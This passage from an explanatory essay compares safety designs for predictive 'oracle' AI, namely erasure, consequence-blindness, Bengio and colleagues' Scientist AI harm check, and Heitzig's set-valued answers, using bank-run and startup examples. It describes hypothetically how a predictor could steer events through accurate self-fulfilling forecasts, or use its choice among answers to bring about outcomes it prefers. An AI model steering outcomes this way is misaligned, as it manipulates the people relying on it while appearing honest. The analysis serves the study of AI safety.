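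Unlike erasure, this design takes account of the reaction to a released forecast. Suppose the bank has a 9% chance of failing once somebody has asked about it, and publishing a forecast adds a third of that forecast to the chance. A forecast of 9% then leads to a 12% chance, as in the earlier example, and the only forecast that matches the resulting chance is 13.5%. The scaffold looks for such a forecast. If there are several, it chooses by written criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. If there are none, it can release the forecast that comes closest.

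A predictor could steer events even if its forecasts were accurate. In one of Bengio and colleagues' examples, a number moves one step up or down each round, and its chance of moving up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. A predictor could forecast 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. The number would then drift towards 10 and stay near it, and every forecast would be accurate.

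Their condition of consequence-invariance rules this out because it requires the predictor to treat up and down symmetrically around zero. Any pull towards 10 must be matched by an equal pull towards −10. But, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, the condition doesn't rule out steering the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

They also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They bound the probability by the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised predictors with similar training error, multiplied by how much training could increase that share. In their example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and serious harm follows only if it misjudges 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1% chance and the mistakes were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would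 be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

However, their theorem doesn't assume independence, and nobody can directly compute either quantity in practice. The argument also covers only harms that need many coordinated errors or very large errors, whereas a single honest forecast could start a bank run. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the guarantee holds when several such predictors interact. Even two ordinary counterfactual oracles can lose their protection by interacting.

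### A harm check that starts after the question

Before releasing a forecast, the scaffold estimates the chance of a harmful event with and without the release. It converts each estimate to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the event happens to the chance that it doesn't. If releasing the forecast would raise the log-odds by at least a set amount, the scaffold withholds it.

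Both estimates assume the same context, which typically includes the question's own context and may include earlier questions. Whatever harm the question has already done is therefore present on both sides. If the harmful event is the bank's failure and withholding the forecast has the same effect as erasing it, the figures are:

| Comparison | Chance of failure | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
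| Asking, compared with not asking | 4% to 9% | 0.86 |
| Releasing, compared with withholding | 9% to 12% | 0.32 |
| The whole consultation | 4% to 12% | 1.19 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the scaffold would release the forecast, although the whole consultation raises the log-odds by more than twice that amount.

The effect of asking doesn't cancel exactly, either. If the question had caused no alarm and publishing the forecast had raised the chance from 4% to 7%, the log-odds would have risen by 0.59, and the scaffold would have withheld the forecast. With the alarm, publication raises the chance from 9% to 12%. That is also three percentage points, but the log-odds rise by only 0.32, which makes the effect of publication look about half as serious.

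Alarm at a refusal has a similar effect. If depositors took a withheld forecast as a bad sign and the chance of failure rose to 10%, releasing the forecast would seem to add only 0.20. If the refusal raised the chance to 12%, releasing the forecast would look harmless. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the safe default and say that cases where it is risky need separate analysis.

They also measure the harm of a whole deployment by comparing the system with one that refuses every question. This could capture some of the damage done by asking, because people who got only refusals would probably ask less. But both cases would still include the first question and the public's knowledge that the system exists, so the comparison would not measure their effects.

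The scaffold should compare releasing the forecast with withholding it, because by then nobody can take the question back. The operators would need a separate check before they ask in public. They could privately have the predictor estimate the bank's chance of failing with and without a public inquiry. Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to handle interventions on released forecasts, so the operators would have to extend its training to interventions on questions.

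### Taking away the choice between answers

Heitzig accepts that an oracle's answers will influence people, since people consult it to be influenced. He objects to letting the oracle choose among self-fulfilling answers, because a capable system could use that choice to bring about outcomes it prefers. He proposes that it report a set of probabilities, selected by a fixed rule.

In his startup example, forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if announced. Under a simple rule, the oracle might announce the smallest set that contains the outcome of announcing that set. But 10% alone and 90% alone both qualify, and neither set contains the other, so the oracle would still have to choose.

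Heitzig's stricter rule allows for readers who believe only part of the answer. A set is *strongly self-consistent* if it contains exactly the outcomes that could follow when readers adopt some part of it. One such part is the empty set, which represents getting no answer. In the example, the startup then has a 40% chance of success, so every acceptable set must contain 40%. This rules out 10% alone and 90% alone. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, a result about order-preserving mappings, guarantees a single smallest acceptable set, which the oracle reports.

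For simple probability questions, Heitzig requires the set to be an interval, which gives the startup's range of 10% to 40%. The oracle works out what would happen if it announced the 40% baseline, then what would happen if it announced that result, and so on, through 31%, 23% and 17% towards 10%. For this to work, reactions to ranges must be restrained, and the reaction to a forecast must change continuously with the forecast and never fall as the forecast rises. When applied to the full collection of sets, the rule gives a single number if the question has no effect through its answer.

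Heitzig also offers a version that includes every self-fulfilling value, which gives a range of 10% to 90% for the startup. This version treats those values equally but gives the founder much less information. He leaves open which version is better. He suggests his approach as a way for the Scientist AI scaffold to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts without discretion.

The baseline describes a world where somebody asked and the oracle refused to answer, not one where nobody asked. Assuming the same reaction to published forecasts as before, the bank's baseline is 9% and its self-fulfilling value is 13.5%, so the oracle reports an interval of 9% to 13.5%. This interval excludes the 4% chance the bank would have had if nobody had asked.

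A small effect of asking can also change the answer drastically. Suppose another startup has the same investors and the same self-fulfilling values, but would have an 82% chance of success if nobody asked. If asking and getting no answer had no effect, the baseline would stay at 82%, repeated forecasting would lead up to 90%, and the answer would be an encouraging 82% to 90%. If the unanswered question lowered the baseline by four points, to 78%, repeated forecasting would lead down to 10%, and the answer would be a mostly discouraging 10% to 78%.

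The rule removes the choice between self-fulfilling answers, but the oracle still has to estimate how people would react to each possible answer. Estimating the baseline at 82% instead of 78% would be enough to produce the encouraging interval. Heitzig would train the network that makes these estimates on accuracy alone, which discourages such errors wherever the estimates can be checked against real outcomes. But he notes that people only see the outcome of the answer actually given, and he lists estimating the other reactions as an open problem. The oracle would sometimes have to refuse to answer so that its baseline could be checked.

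### Which harms does each approach address?

The approaches mostly deal with steering, and none of them makes a public question harmless.

| Approach | Steering by the oracle | Wrong forecasts | Damage done by asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Removes the incentive if the oracle is myopic and causal | Reports 9%, which is right only for an erased answer | Remains |
| Consequence-blindness | Removes it | Depends on which world the oracle describes | Remains |
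| Scientist AI | Removes any training reward for it | Accounts for the reaction to the forecast and reports 13.5% | Remains, and the harm check largely misses it |
| Set-valued oracle | Removes the choice between self-fulfilling answers | Gives a range that includes the effect of asking, 9% to 13.5% | Remains |

A source of error can be dangerous even when the oracle doesn't steer events. Suppose the regulator, with its 5% threshold for taking over a bank, asked about 1,000 banks that each had a 4% chance of failing if left alone. An honest, consequence-blind oracle could report 9% for each bank, and the regulator would take over nearly 1,000 sound banks. Training the oracle on secret questions or asking for a path-specific forecast could prevent this.

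A better forecast wouldn't calm depositors who had already heard about the inquiry, so the people who ask have to decide whether an answer is worth the damage. If the regulator asked about 1,000 banks openly and published the forecasts, 120 would fail instead of 40. It would have to use the forecasts to save 80 of those 120 banks to make up for the harm of consulting the oracle. If it could ask in secret and keep the forecasts to itself, only 40 would fail without its help, and each one it saved would be a gain.
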